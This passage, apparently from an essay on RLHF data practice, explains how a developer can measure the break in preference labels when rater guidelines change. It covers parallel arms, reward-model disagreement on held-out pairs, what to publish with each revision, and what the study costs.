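| | Cautious share, old guideline | Cautious share, new guideline | Score gap learned, old | Score gap learned, new |
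|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 60% | 80% | +0.41 | +1.39 |
| Everyday prompts | 60% | 40% | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| All prompts | 60% | 60% | | |

The overall break is zero. But a reward model trained on the old labels scores cautious responses slightly higher on all prompts, while one trained on the new labels scores them much higher on medical prompts and lower on everyday ones. If every pair has the average gap for its topic, the two models rank half of all pairs differently.

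To look for such differences, the developer sets aside 1,600 of the 8,000 pairs and trains a reward model on each arm's labels for the other 6,400, with the same starting model and settings. The developer then compares which answer each model scores higher in the 1,600 pairs. It shouldn't compare raw scores, because adding 10 points to both answers' scores wouldn't change which answer a model scores higher.

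Two reward models will disagree on some pairs even if the guideline had no effect. The developer can estimate this baseline disagreement by splitting the raters in each arm into two random halves and training a model on each half. Suppose models from the same arm disagree on 12% of the held-out pairs and models from different arms disagree on 20%. The guideline then accounts for about 8 percentage points of disagreement. Someone should also read the pairs on which the arms consistently disagree, because results by topic would have revealed the problem in the table but would miss a new dislike of long answers that affected every topic equally.

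Kern and colleagues came close to this comparison in their hate speech experiment. Three of their five versions produced almost the same share of offensive labels, between 58.5% and 59.0%, but chance-corrected agreement between those versions' majority labels for each tweet was only 0.73 to 0.74. Models trained on the three versions agreed better, at 0.86 to 0.88, so much of the disagreement in the labels was probably noise that training averaged out. The experiment didn't compare two models trained on the same version, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from the screens. The model trained on the single-screen version agreed least with the others, at 0.68 to 0.75.

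When the developer uses its two reward models to pick the best of many answers, raters from both arms should judge the picks. If only raters from the new arm judged them, the new reward model would probably look better just because it had learned that arm's instructions. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, the reward model trained on an AI's comparisons had a clear lead only when human raters also judged by comparison.

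### What to publish with each revision

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that preference datasets typically record the prompt, the answers and the label, but not the conditions under which people rated them. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The developer should publish, or at least keep for its own staff:

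- The full text of both guidelines, pictures of both screens, and the answers given to raters' questions.
- The reason for the revision, and whether it changed what the developer wanted to measure.
- The dates of the pilot, freeze, overlap and switch, with any technical problems along the way.
- The overlap data, with the guideline version, screen, time and an anonymous rater number for each label.
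- The estimated break, its confidence interval, and the smallest break that the study could reliably have detected.
- The same estimates by topic, and the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagree.
- Advice on which adjustment to use, and for which months.

Much of this follows van den Brakel and colleagues' 2008 list for survey redesigns. The results by topic are particularly important because a guideline break of 4 points could be an average of 16 points on medical prompts, if they make up a fifth of the total, and 1 point on everything else. With 1,600 medical pairs, the 16-point estimate would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is precise enough to use.

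A company that does not want to release its labels to competitors can still publish the guidelines, the dates and the estimates. These are enough for an outsider to know where the break is and roughly how large it is.

### Cost, delay and the worse guideline

The developer would collect the labels for the screen comparison anyway, and it can train on the new-guideline labels from weeks 8 to 11. These are the extra ones, at an assumed $5 each:

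| | Extra labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Old guideline, weeks 8 to 11 | 8,000 | $40,000 |
| Stored answers | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| Old guideline, next two quarters | 13,000 | $65,000 |
| Total | 26,000 | $130,000 |

The labels would cost $26,000 in total at $1 each, or $260,000 at $10 each, not including training sessions and staff time. For comparison, Lambert puts the cost of a smaller data contract at about $500,000.

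This is a lot to spend on a chart that few people look at. For the Dutch travel survey, the transport ministry paid part of the cost of running both designs because it needed the figures. A developer could ask which of its teams would pay to keep a trend. If none would, it should start a new series and mark the date of the change. To keep the trend for less money, a developer can drop the later old-guideline arm, which halves the cost, but it would then have to assume that the break stays the same size.

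The delay is shorter than it looks on the calendar, because the new guideline needs its pilot and a week of training in any case and couldn't start before week 8. The study holds back only half of the raters, for five weeks. It also delays the new screen, which could otherwise go to everyone in week 3. If the guideline is more urgent than the screen, the developer can test it first and use the raters' earlier labels as the baseline.

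The most serious objection is that the developer would keep using a guideline it believes is worse. For a survey agency, this would mean publishing figures it no longer trusts. A developer can use the old arm's labels for measurement and leave them out of training, so it has fewer labels to train on but the faulty guideline doesn't affect the chatbot. If the old guideline is so bad that nobody wants to wait, for example because it leads raters to reward dangerous drug advice, the developer can switch production at once, as long as it holds back some randomly chosen raters who haven't read the new text. A month later, those raters can judge stored answers under the old guideline while their colleagues judge the same answers under the new one.

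The new guideline may also be no better than the old one. Raters may find it confusing, or apply the medical passage to every question about food. Van den Brakel and colleagues count protection against such failures as a major advantage of a parallel run, because the old method will still have produced usable data if the new one fails.
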